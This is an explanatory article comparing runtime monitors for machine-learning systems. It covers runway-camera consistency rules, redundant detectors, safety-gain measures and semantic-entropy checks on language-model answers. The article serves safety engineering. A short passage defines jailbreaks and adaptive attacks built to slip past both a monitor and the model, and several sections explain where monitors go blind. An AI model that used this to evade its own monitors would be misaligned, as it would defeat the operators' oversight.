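# Runtime monitors for machine-learning systems: consistency checks, robustness checks and attack detection compared

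## What a monitor is and how it is attached to a model

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a machine-learning model in use and accepts or flags each case. A machine-learning model is a function that engineers fit to examples instead of writing rule by rule. It turns inputs such as photographs or typed questions into outputs that people and other programs act on, and the monitor is meant to stop some of those outputs. When the monitor flags a case, the system needs a fallback, such as refusing to answer or handing control to a person.

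Safety engineers used monitors before systems included machine learning. On an industrial robot, a monitor can compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, and trigger a stop when the gap is too small. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) explain that this approach is hard to apply to a camera because, while a rule for a laser reading is simple to write, a rule over raw pixels tends to be far too cautious or impossible to run.

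### Why testing before deployment falls short

Before release, developers test a model on examples kept out of training. DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, treats such tests as only one part of verification, because testing cannot show the absence of errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem is worse for learned models, because a good score on a finite test set does not reveal whether a network has learned a mechanism that generalises or a spurious correlation that also happens to hold in the test images.

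Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours for large aircraft. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, observed that published models seldom exceed 99 per cent accuracy. The two figures measure different things, since designers of critical systems remove single points of failure so that one wrong prediction should not cause an accident by itself. Kaakai and Raffi are more concerned about a model that keeps making wrong predictions long enough for another fault to occur at the same time.

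Ferreira and colleagues give further reasons why offline measures are not enough. A learned model has no full specification to test against, engineers cannot easily trace how it reached an output, and the range of possible images is too large to cover. The model's confidence score does not help much, because networks can be wrong with high confidence.

Conditions also change after a system is released. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes silent failures, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their quality deteriorates. Ordinary software monitoring, which tracks delays and error codes, can miss these failures.

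One example is a camera system that guides a landing aircraft. The camera photographs the runway, a neural network marks the runway in the image, and software calculates the aircraft's position from that mark and the runway's known geometry. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can then shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, according to Valentin and colleagues.

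A chat assistant is a language model, a network trained on text, that answers typed requests, sometimes after fetching documents or calling other programs. There is rarely one correct answer to compare its output against. Naveed and colleagues list correctness, relevance, faithfulness to source material, toxicity and compliance with policy among the things operators watch, and *AI Application Operations* (2026) adds whether citations are accurate and how the system refuses requests. An assistant that acts through tools can reach a correct result through an unsafe action that doesn't show in the final reply, so operators need to watch the intermediate steps as well.

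Evidence that monitors work in service is limited. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation and only nine had an evaluation in live production. For generative systems, most of the evidence comes from practitioners' writing and vendors' claims.

### What a monitor can observe

The first signal available to a monitor is the input. For the runway camera, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compute the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of each image. They flag the image if any of these values falls at the extremes of its range in the training images. For the assistant, the input is the text of the prompt.

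Between input and output lie the activations. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using learned weights and passes a new list upward. Activations are these intermediate numbers, and they differ for every input. A probe is a small classifier that reads them and returns a verdict of its own. (Kaakai and Raffi use the same word for a measuring point in code or hardware.)

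Valentin and colleagues built something of this sort for runway images. Their network divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and computes 384 numbers for each patch. They decomposed these lists into 512 recurring directions, which they call atoms, only a few of which are active at once. Some atoms respond to runway edges and threshold markings, others to the look of a particular simulator. The classifier then computes

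p = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ)

where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active in a summary of the image and 0 otherwise, and σ squeezes the sum into a probability that the image contains what the network needs. The researchers forced b to be zero or negative and every βⱼ to be zero or positive. An image with no relevant atoms therefore leans towards rejection, and each active atom can only count in its favour.

Using 34 of the 512 atoms, the classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.96 in separating image crops that contained the runway from crops that contained none of its four corners. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. This distinction is fairly easy to make because a crop without the runway has no right answer. The experiment does not show that the classifier would catch a runway corner placed three pixels off.

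Outputs are the simplest thing for a monitor to read, such as a box around the runway with a confidence score, or the text of a reply. They carry less detail than the activations, so a monitor often needs extra context to judge them. Other sensors can supply some of this context. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a camera model's results with laser measurements or with a second camera. Such checks work for tasks that involve geometry, but laser measurements cannot confirm, for example, that an image shows a cat.

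A monitor can also use past cases, by keeping the previous frames of a video or the earlier turns of a conversation, or by learning from recorded failures. For example, one system predicts when a self-driving car will hand control back to its driver. It learns from the sequences that led up to earlier handovers.

Some models are trained to predict their own failures, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that any change to the monitor then requires retraining the model. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) covers only external monitors for a related reason. External monitors leave the network unchanged, so it keeps any certification it has obtained.

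### Before the model, after it or alongside

Dario and colleagues connect their runway monitors in series. The system first checks the aircraft's position and attitude, then checks the image properties, then runs the network that finds the runway, and finally checks the network's internal features. The first two checks can run before the network because they don't need anything it computes. A cascade is a series in which a monitor that takes little computation screens every input and passes only suspicious ones to a monitor that takes more.

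Kaakai and Raffi put the monitor alongside the model instead. It receives the model's inputs, outputs and some internal states, and issues a verdict. A separate controller combines the verdict with the model's output and determines the system's final output.

In a chat assistant, the way the monitor is attached affects how long people wait. A prompt check that runs in series with the model delays every reply by its own running time. A prompt check that runs in parallel adds no delay if it finishes before the reply does, but the operator pays to compute replies that the monitor then rejects. In both arrangements, a check on the complete reply has to wait until the reply is finished, so the operator must either hold the text back until the check is done or let people read it unchecked.

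A monitor can judge cases one at a time or as a stream. Over a stream, it can detect drift, a gradual change in the incoming data that no single case would reveal. Such a monitor can alert an operator that performance has probably dropped this week, but it cannot identify which answers were wrong.

However it is attached, the monitor should not fail together with the model, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Kaakai and Raffi make avoiding this one of their design principles. For example, fog that hides the runway from the detector may also mislead a monitor that reads the same image, but it does not affect a satellite position fix.

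### Three kinds of monitor and two other ways to divide them

A consistency monitor flags outputs that contradict each other, a rule, another sensor or another model. For example, it can flag a detected runway that disappears for one frame and then reappears, or an assistant that gives two dates for the same event. This check doesn't require the correct answer, because conflicting answers cannot all be right.

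A robustness monitor flags outputs that change, or could change, when the input changes slightly. It may run the model again on altered copies of the input, or calculate the robustness radius, which is the largest distance from an input within which the model's answer cannot change. A certificate is a proof that the answer is stable within a given distance, though some certificates hold only with a stated probability. Robustness monitors rely on the hypothesis, stated by Ferreira and colleagues, that small perturbations should not change a network's output on a valid input, although a stable answer can still be wrong.

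An attack detector flags inputs or exchanges that look deliberately made to cause a failure. An attack on the runway camera might use an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. An attack on the assistant might use a jailbreak, a prompt strategy that gets a language model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the monitor and designs the input to get past both the monitor and the model.

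These kinds of monitor overlap, because a technique built for one question often serves another. Developers use robustness checks mostly to find attacks. Schotschneider and colleagues cite work in which adversarial examples had much smaller robustness radii than correctly classified images. They also cite a detector that uses a consistency check to find adversarial perturbations, comparing the edges in a photograph with the edges in the depth map and scene labelling that the network derived from it. Surveys also classify the checks differently. Schotschneider and colleagues place the robustness radius under input monitoring, while Ferreira and colleagues list checks on input perturbation under outputs.

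Dario and colleagues divide monitors by the region of input space they guard:

- An operational-domain monitor checks whether the system is working under the conditions its designers specified. For the runway camera these include clear daylight, a fully visible runway and a position inside a defined approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out.
- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the data the model was trained on, and under their definition it may read only the input and accompanying data.
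- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular model has failed. Anything that reads activations or outputs belongs here.

Kaakai and Raffi classify monitors by the period of time they cover. Suppose a model's output should stay between two bounds. A present-time monitor flags the output when it crosses a bound. A near-past monitor checks a window of recent outputs and flags an output that has begun to oscillate, even within the bounds. A near-future monitor extrapolates a steep trend and flags it before the output crosses a bound. When Kaakai and Raffi published, only present-time monitors had been built and evaluated, on photographs of welds in a car-parts plant.

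| Kind of monitor | Place in the scheme of Dario and colleagues | Place in the scheme of Kaakai and Raffi |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Out-of-model-scope, which lists consistency checks by name | Present for a cross-check between sensors, near past for flicker |
| Robustness | Out-of-model-scope by its design rule, since the check reads outputs | Present |
| Attack detector | Out-of-model-scope by target; alongside the out-of-distribution monitors if it reads only the input | Present for one input, near past for a series of queries |

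The same satellite position fix can be used in two kinds of monitoring. Using it to check that the aircraft is inside the approach cone is operational-domain monitoring, while comparing it with the position derived from the camera is a consistency check on the model's output.

### Four outcomes and three measures

Each verdict has one of four outcomes. A flag on a model error is a true positive (TP), and a flag on a correct output is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. An error that the monitor accepts is a false negative (FN), or miss, and a correct output that it accepts is a true negative. In object detection, "true positive" instead means a correctly located object.

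Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for what a monitor does to a system. In the simplified form that Dario and colleagues use for single images, with n the number of all cases, they are:

- safety gain = TP/n
- residual hazard = FN/n
- availability cost = FP/n

In this example, the model gets 200 of 1,000 runway images wrong, close to the share of 0.202 that Dario and colleagues measured for their own detector. The counts for the two monitors in the middle of the table are invented.

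| Monitor | Errors flagged (TP) | Errors accepted (FN) | Correct images flagged (FP) | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Moderate | 120 | 80 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Strict | 190 | 10 | 310 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Flags everything | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to 0.20, the base rate of errors before monitoring. A monitor can only change how that total is split between the two. The moderate monitor discards one good image for every two errors it catches. The strict monitor catches 70 more errors than the moderate one and discards 250 more good images.

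In this form the measures treat all errors alike. Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if the predicted box overlaps the true one by less than 70 per cent (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover), so a slightly misplaced box counts as much as a missed runway. The original measures allow returns to depend on the situation. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) defined separate safety and mission returns when it applied the measures to a driving monitor.

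### Wrong, unusual and hostile

The formulas take model error as the target. Much of the research on monitors aims at unusual inputs instead, and Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is a poor substitute. They write the scope of a model f as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the right answer for input x. A perfect error monitor flags exactly the inputs outside this set. The set belongs to one model, and a second network trained on the same data would have a different one. Whether an input is unusual depends on the training data alone.

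Their example uses a network that classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles with an accuracy of 0.937. Accuracy drops to 0.804 when the images are brightened by a factor of 2, and to 0.379 at a factor of 4. A monitor that detected brightened images perfectly would still reject correct predictions and miss errors. On 1,000 images at factor 2, it would flag them all, for a safety gain of 0.196 and an availability cost of 0.804. On 1,000 untouched images, it would flag none and miss all 63 errors.

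Evaluations can obscure this difference. An independent French laboratory tested the brightness and blur monitors of Kaakai and Raffi on 11,000 weld images and found that they detected between 90 and 100 per cent of the degraded ones. The laboratory counted an alarm as correct if the image was noticeably degraded, even if the weld classifier had classified it correctly, so the figure does not measure how many classification errors the monitors would stop.

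Papers define "out-of-model-scope" differently. Guérin and colleagues use it for every input on which the model errs. Valentin and colleagues use it more narrowly, for inputs where the network's activations lack the features that its prediction relies on, which is a likely cause of error.

An attack is different again because it is defined by someone's intention. Researchers disagree on how to classify attacks. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, count malicious inputs as out-of-distribution data, while Dario and colleagues list them as a known source of in-distribution errors. Both positions are defensible, since an adversarial image looks to a person like an ordinary training image but contains a pattern that no camera would have produced by chance.

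Attacks can also fail. If an assistant properly refuses a jailbreak attempt, the model has made no error, and the prompt may have been written in ordinary language. A flag on that exchange is a true positive for an attack detector but a false alarm for a monitor of model errors. If the jailbreak succeeds, the reply may be factually accurate even though the safeguards should have prevented it. The operator of an assistant therefore has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can fill in the table above.

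## Consistency checks with rules, time and redundant models

An error is easier to define for the runway camera than for a chat assistant, because the detected box either matches the runway or does not. The correct box is not available during a landing, however, so a consistency monitor compares the detector's box with other information the system has, such as known facts about runways, boxes from earlier frames, another sensor's reading or a second detector's output.

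### A rule on a single box

With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, an object W metres wide at a distance of d metres appears 1,000 × W/d pixels wide. In the approach cone that Dario and colleagues use, the aircraft is between 5,556 and 148 metres from the runway, so the near end of a 45-metre-wide runway should appear between about 8 and 304 pixels wide. A box with a width outside this range is probably wrong.

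Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, proposed a general way to write such checks. In ordinary programming, an assertion is a line of code that tests a condition the programmer expects to hold. A model assertion is a function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, where 0 means that it found nothing wrong. The runway rule could look like this:

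```
def width_rule(box):
    if box.width < 8:
        return 8 - box.width
    if box.width > 304:
        return box.width - 304
    return 0
```

A box 3 pixels wide scores 5, and a box 404 pixels wide scores 100. The scores only need to rank cases by severity, so developers don't have to turn them into probabilities.

A rule about the shape of the runway's box needs more geometry, because the shape changes with the aircraft's position. On a three-degree descent, a runway seen head-on fills a tall, narrow box at the start of the approach (about 8 by 18 pixels) and a wide, flat one at the end (304 by 50). The cone also allows the aircraft to be four degrees to one side. At 2 kilometres, the runway then lies diagonally across the image, and its box is about 58 pixels wide instead of 22. A rule that ignores the aircraft's position has to allow for all these shapes, so it may also accept a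 taxiway.

Developers can also learn the limits from data. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, divided images from a driving dataset into 54 regions. For each region and type of object, their program recorded the smallest and largest box in the training labels. The monitor flags a box if its size falls outside that range, or if that type of object never appeared in that region. In one case, it flagged a traffic light that the detector had labelled a van, because no van in the training data was that small in that part of the image.

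The researchers tested the monitor by altering correct labels at random. It caught 47 of 50 wrong sizes with 6 false alarms, and 27 of 34 wrong positions with 5 false alarms. They attributed the weaker result on position to a lack of variety in the scenes the monitor had learned from. A runway monitor built from scenes at a few airports could have the same problem at a new airport.

### Rules over time

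An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second moves 7 metres between frames if the camera takes ten frames per second. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the runway's width in the image should therefore grow by less than a tenth of a pixel from one frame to the next. A jump from 22 to 40 pixels is inconsistent with this, even though both widths pass the single-box rule.

For these checks, Kang and colleagues ask the developer for a function that identifies each object, a function that lists the attributes that should stay the same, and a time T. By default, an object may appear or disappear only once within T seconds. If T is one second and the runway box vanishes for three frames and then returns, the monitor counts two changes and raises an alarm. Because one disappearance is allowed, the monitor raises no alarm when the box first vanishes, and this rule never raises one if the detector loses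 the runway for good.

Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule that flags a lost object unless it was near the side of the image, where it could have moved out of view. They also check for changed labels. Ordinary tracking software matches only objects with the same label, so a car that the detector relabels as a van looks like one object leaving and another arriving. Their monitor hides the labels, tracks the objects, restores the labels and compares them. The runway detector has only one label, but a version that also marked taxiways could use this check.

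In the tests with altered labels, the monitor caught all 180 label changes with 2 false alarms, and 109 of 112 lost objects with 10 false alarms. The researchers then ran it on a real detector's output in five driving scenes and checked the alarms by hand. Of the 786 alarms, 685 (87 per cent) were correct. Most of the false alarms came from the rule on lost objects.

Kang and colleagues tested assertions in four applications. For each assertion, they drew 50 alarms at random and checked whether each one reflected a real model error.

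| Application | Condition that raises an alarm | Alarms with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Television news | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 100% |
| Heart recordings | The diagnosis switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Street video | A vehicle disappears briefly | 96% |
| Street video | A vehicle appears briefly | 88% |
| Street video and driving | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
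| Driving | Camera and laser detections disagree | 98% |

The detector had high confidence in some of its wrong boxes in the street video, up to the 94th percentile of all boxes. A monitor that only flagged low confidence would have accepted them. The percentages in the table cover only cases that raised an alarm, so they do not show how many errors the assertions missed. The researchers' contacts already knew that the news recordings were problematic, and the street-video detector was a 2016 design trained on still photographs. The results are good evidence that simple rules can find real errors, but they do not show how often current detectors would trigger those rules.

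### Agreement with another sensor

For self-driving cars, Kang and colleagues compared a camera detector with one that used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Their example function counts the lidar boxes that overlap no camera box and uses the count as the severity score. Because it checks only the lidar boxes, it finds objects that the camera detector missed but not its false detections. Finding both also requires checking for camera boxes that overlap no lidar box.

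On the aircraft, the monitor can take the position from a satellite receiver and the attitude from an inertial sensor. It uses them to calculate where the runway's corners should appear in the image, draws the expected box and measures how far the detected box is from it. This removes the ambiguity about shape, because the position data show whether the aircraft is off to one side.

The precision of this check depends on the other sensors. With the camera assumed above, an attitude error of half a degree moves the expected box by about nine pixels. A monitor that has to tolerate this shift will accept many of the two- or three-pixel errors that, at long range, can move the estimated position by hundreds of metres. Comparing two data sources also requires software to combine them, and Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues warn in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that this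 step can introduce its own errors.

A disagreement shows that at least one source is wrong, but not which one. If the sources disagree about what an object is, a laser cannot determine which is right. This matters in an example from Ferreira and colleagues, where an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle.

### Predicting a missed object

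A detector that misses a person in every frame produces no box for a rule to examine. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for such cases. It compares the internal activations of a detector called YOLOv8 with the output of DINO, a general-purpose image model that processes the same picture. Trained encoders turn the two into lists of 64 numbers, u and v, and the monitor calculates their cosine similarity:

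s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result, s, is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The monitor flags the image if s is below a threshold. The researchers trained the monitor on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed at least one person, and set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

On 2,693 test photographs, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5 per cent. With the best alternative, a classifier that used only DINO's output, the rate was 69.1 per cent. The monitor raises the rate by holding back images in which the detector probably missed someone, not by finding the missing people.

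The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six unfamiliar domains, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives the figure of 85 per cent for new visual domains too, but its own results contradict this.

### The arithmetic of redundant models

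Engineers can also run two or more separately built models on the same task, an arrangement called an N-version system. If two models each err on 10 per cent of inputs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. In practice, hard inputs tend to be hard for both. If p is the error rate of each model and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

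p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models always err together.

Suppose the aircraft uses model A, and the monitor flags every answer that differs from model B's. The table shows the worst case, in which the models give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong, no alarm (residual hazard) | Only A wrong, alarm (safety gain) | Only B wrong, alarm (availability cost) |
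|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the monitor misses 64 per cent of A's errors. It also rejects one correct answer for every error it catches, because B errs as often as A. The real result can be better than the table shows, because the monitor still raises an alarm when both models are wrong in different ways. This does not apply to missed runways, because two detectors that both miss a runway give the same answer.

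Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* that the term ρp, the correlation times the error rate, then dominates the probability that both models are wrong. If each model errs once in 10,000 cases and the errors are independent, both are wrong once in 100 million cases. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that to about once in a million.

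Showing that the correlation is low enough is also hard. By their calculation, it takes roughly as many test cases as testing the combined system directly, which is hundreds of millions in this example. The same formula applies to two monitors on one model, and a similar problem affects repeated answers from one language model.

### Measured correlation between vision models

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and small colour photographs. They varied whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and initialisation method. When the networks shared training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. With separate data, it fell to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Changing the architecture or initialisation method made almost no difference to the correlation.

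On images of letters, the networks with separate data were each wrong slightly more than 10 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.58, two such networks would both be wrong on about 6 per cent of images, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. The researchers could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but each network then became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional object reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to treat the errors as independent.

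These were small networks on academic datasets. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested full object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. YOLOv8n made at least one error on 31.1 per cent of the images, and the published figures imply that RT-DETR did so on 39.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12 per cent of images. Both were wrong on 29 per cent, a correlation of about 0.74.

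That figure overstates the blind spot of a disagreement check, because two detectors can make different mistakes in the same image. Nagao and Machida therefore counted errors object by object as well, including detections of objects that were not there. With two models, both were wrong on an average of 9.6 per cent of objects, and exactly one was wrong on 17.9 per cent. With five models, all were wrong on 4.4 per cent, but only some were wrong on 32.8 per cent. Adding models shrinks the blind spot but gives the system more disagreements to resolve, and voting cannot correct an error that every model makes.

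The share of objects that both detectors got wrong depended on which models were paired. Among 21 pairs, it was lowest for FCOS and SSD, at 7.1 per cent, and these differ in design. Pairs within the YOLO family shared errors on 14.5 to 15.6 per cent of objects. The share was highest for SSD and YOLOv5n, at 15.8 per cent, although these also differ in design. Developers therefore need to measure shared errors for the models they intend to use.

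Adding cameras reduced common errors less than adding models did. One detector fed by five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres from the centre, had about the same share of common errors as two different detectors fed by one camera.

### What the checks cost

A rule on a box needs a few comparisons per frame. Kang and colleagues wrote each of their assertions in at most 60 lines of code, including shared helper functions. Rules that follow objects over time take more computation if they need tracking software. Chen and colleagues' monitor took 0.04 to 0.07 seconds per check on average and at most 0.155 seconds, mostly because of the tracker. At ten frames per second, the slowest checks would still be running when the next frame arrived.

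The larger difficulty with rules is that writing them takes expertise. Dario and colleagues note that consistency checks tend to be specific to one application and to require domain knowledge. For example, the 30-second limit for heart recordings came from European cardiology guidelines. Rules also need suitable data. Kang and colleagues could not check for flicker in their driving dataset because it contained only two frames per second.

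A second model of the same size doubles the computing and delays the result unless there is enough hardware to run both models in parallel. The missed-person monitor adds a similar amount of computing because it runs DINO on each image in addition to the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video, but they did not measure the delay. Using separate training data lowered the correlation in experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, but it requires collecting and labelling more images.

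### Consistent and still wrong

Outputs that agree can still be wrong. Suppose the detector marks a parallel runway 200 metres to the side of the correct one. The box has a plausible size and moves smoothly from frame to frame, and a second detector may well choose the same runway. The comparison with the satellite position would catch this error, because from 2 kilometres away the box would be about 100 pixels from where it should be.

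A smaller error can pass all four checks. Suppose the people who labelled the training images mistakenly included a 120-metre paved strip in front of the runway. Two detectors trained on those labels would both draw the box too long in every frame. At 2 kilometres the difference is about three pixels, well within the nine that the sensor comparison has to tolerate. The software could then place the aircraft 120 metres closer to the runway than it is, without any monitor raising an alarm.

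## Consistency checks on language models' answers

Geometry limits how the bounding box around a runway can look, so a monitor can test the box against a rule. Few answers from a chat assistant come with such limits. If a user asks when a local museum opened, 1962 and 1974 are equally plausible, and neither breaks a rule. A monitor can still send the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

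The answers can differ because a language model generates text partly at random. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. If the probabilities strongly favour one answer, repeated runs give that answer almost every time, but otherwise each run may produce a different year.

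*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model that confabulates sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are identical. Confabulations are a subset of hallucinations, which are fluent outputs that are false or unsupported. A mistake that a model repeats because it was in the training data is a hallucination but not a confabulation.

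### Semantic entropy step by step

Comparing the exact wording of the answers would cause many false alarms, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies instead. The calculation has three steps:

1. The monitor runs the model several times on the same question. Farquhar and colleagues generated ten answers at a temperature of 1. They also generated one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and this was the answer they marked right or wrong.
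2. It groups the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether one answer entails another, which means that if the first is true, the second must be true as well. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The monitor compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
3. It calculates the entropy over the groups:

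H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the result is measured in nats. This discrete version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses token probabilities, but the two performed about equally well.

Suppose seven of ten answers give 1962 as the year the museum opened and three give 1974. The entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61 nats. Ten different years would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten answers give 1974, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0.

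If the museum really opened in 1962, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 nats makes two mistakes. It flags the 7 to 3 split, although the most common answer is correct, and accepts the ten identical wrong answers.

The grouping can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method split the answers into two groups and flagged a correct answer.

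SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) also samples several outputs, but uses them to look for hallucinated sentences (*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, 2026). It checks how far the samples disagree with what the model wrote. This is useful for long replies because a monitor can flag one sentence and leave the rest.

Semantic entropy needs extra steps for long replies because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated three new answers to each question, calculated the entropy over these and the original claim, and averaged the results across each claim's questions.

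### What the 2024 study found

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (learned weights). They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches, and school mathematics. Some of these questions normally come with a passage containing the answer, but the researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes with them.

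Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691. A method that shows the model its sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true scored 0.698, and a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong scored 0.687.

Every wrong answer counts as a target in these scores, including repeated mistakes that the method is not designed to find. The researchers therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. But 0.790 is the relevant figure for an operator who wants to stop all wrong answers.

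They also tested the discrete version on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. It detected false claims better than two methods that involved asking the model about its own claims, although one of those methods did slightly better once the monitor rejected the most suspicious 20 per cent of claims.

### Errors that a model repeats

Later studies measured how often sampling fails to detect hallucinations. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, gave ten identical answers for about 12 per cent of its hallucinations on a set of general-knowledge questions. The entropy of these answers is 0, the lowest possible value, so any threshold that flags them also flags every other answer.

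Semantic entropy is much worse at detecting wrong answers to questions that people also often get wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones. The two ranges overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes trained on the model's activations had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92.

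*BEACON* (2026) reports a similarly low AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT. These figures are weaker evidence because they come from the developers of a competing method, who used their own benchmark.

Agreement among a model's answers is not necessarily more informative when the model is more capable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests that 53 students ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. For each question, the students generated 50 answers and recorded the share that matched the most common one. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice set with four options per question, so the answers did not need to be grouped by meaning.

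The table shows what would happen if a monitor accepted the most common answer only when at least 80 per cent of the samples agreed. The last three columns follow from Ding's figures.

| Model | Wrong before monitoring | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
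| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

With GPT-4.1, the monitor would discard almost a quarter of the answers, and the error rate of the rest would be only four percentage points lower. GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate than the mini version on these questions, but its answers agreed more often. Ding suggests that training on human feedback may concentrate probability on one answer without making it more likely to be correct, but did not test this. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement depended on their order.

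The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions, and GPT-4.1 again showed more agreement but was no more accurate. In a small check of three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, the most capable one was also overconfident. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the error rates do not apply to everyday use of an assistant.

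The sampling temperature also matters. *HACK* (2025) found that more of the hallucinations from Mistral models had low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. An assistant may answer users at a low temperature to keep its replies predictable, but the monitor should then draw its samples at a higher temperature.

### What each method costs

According to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), sampling five to ten answers takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one. Grouping the answers by meaning adds entailment checks. If ten answers all mean the same, the monitor makes nine comparisons, each with a check in both directions, for a total of 18 checks. If all ten differ, it makes 45 comparisons and up to 90 checks. Generating the samples in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation.

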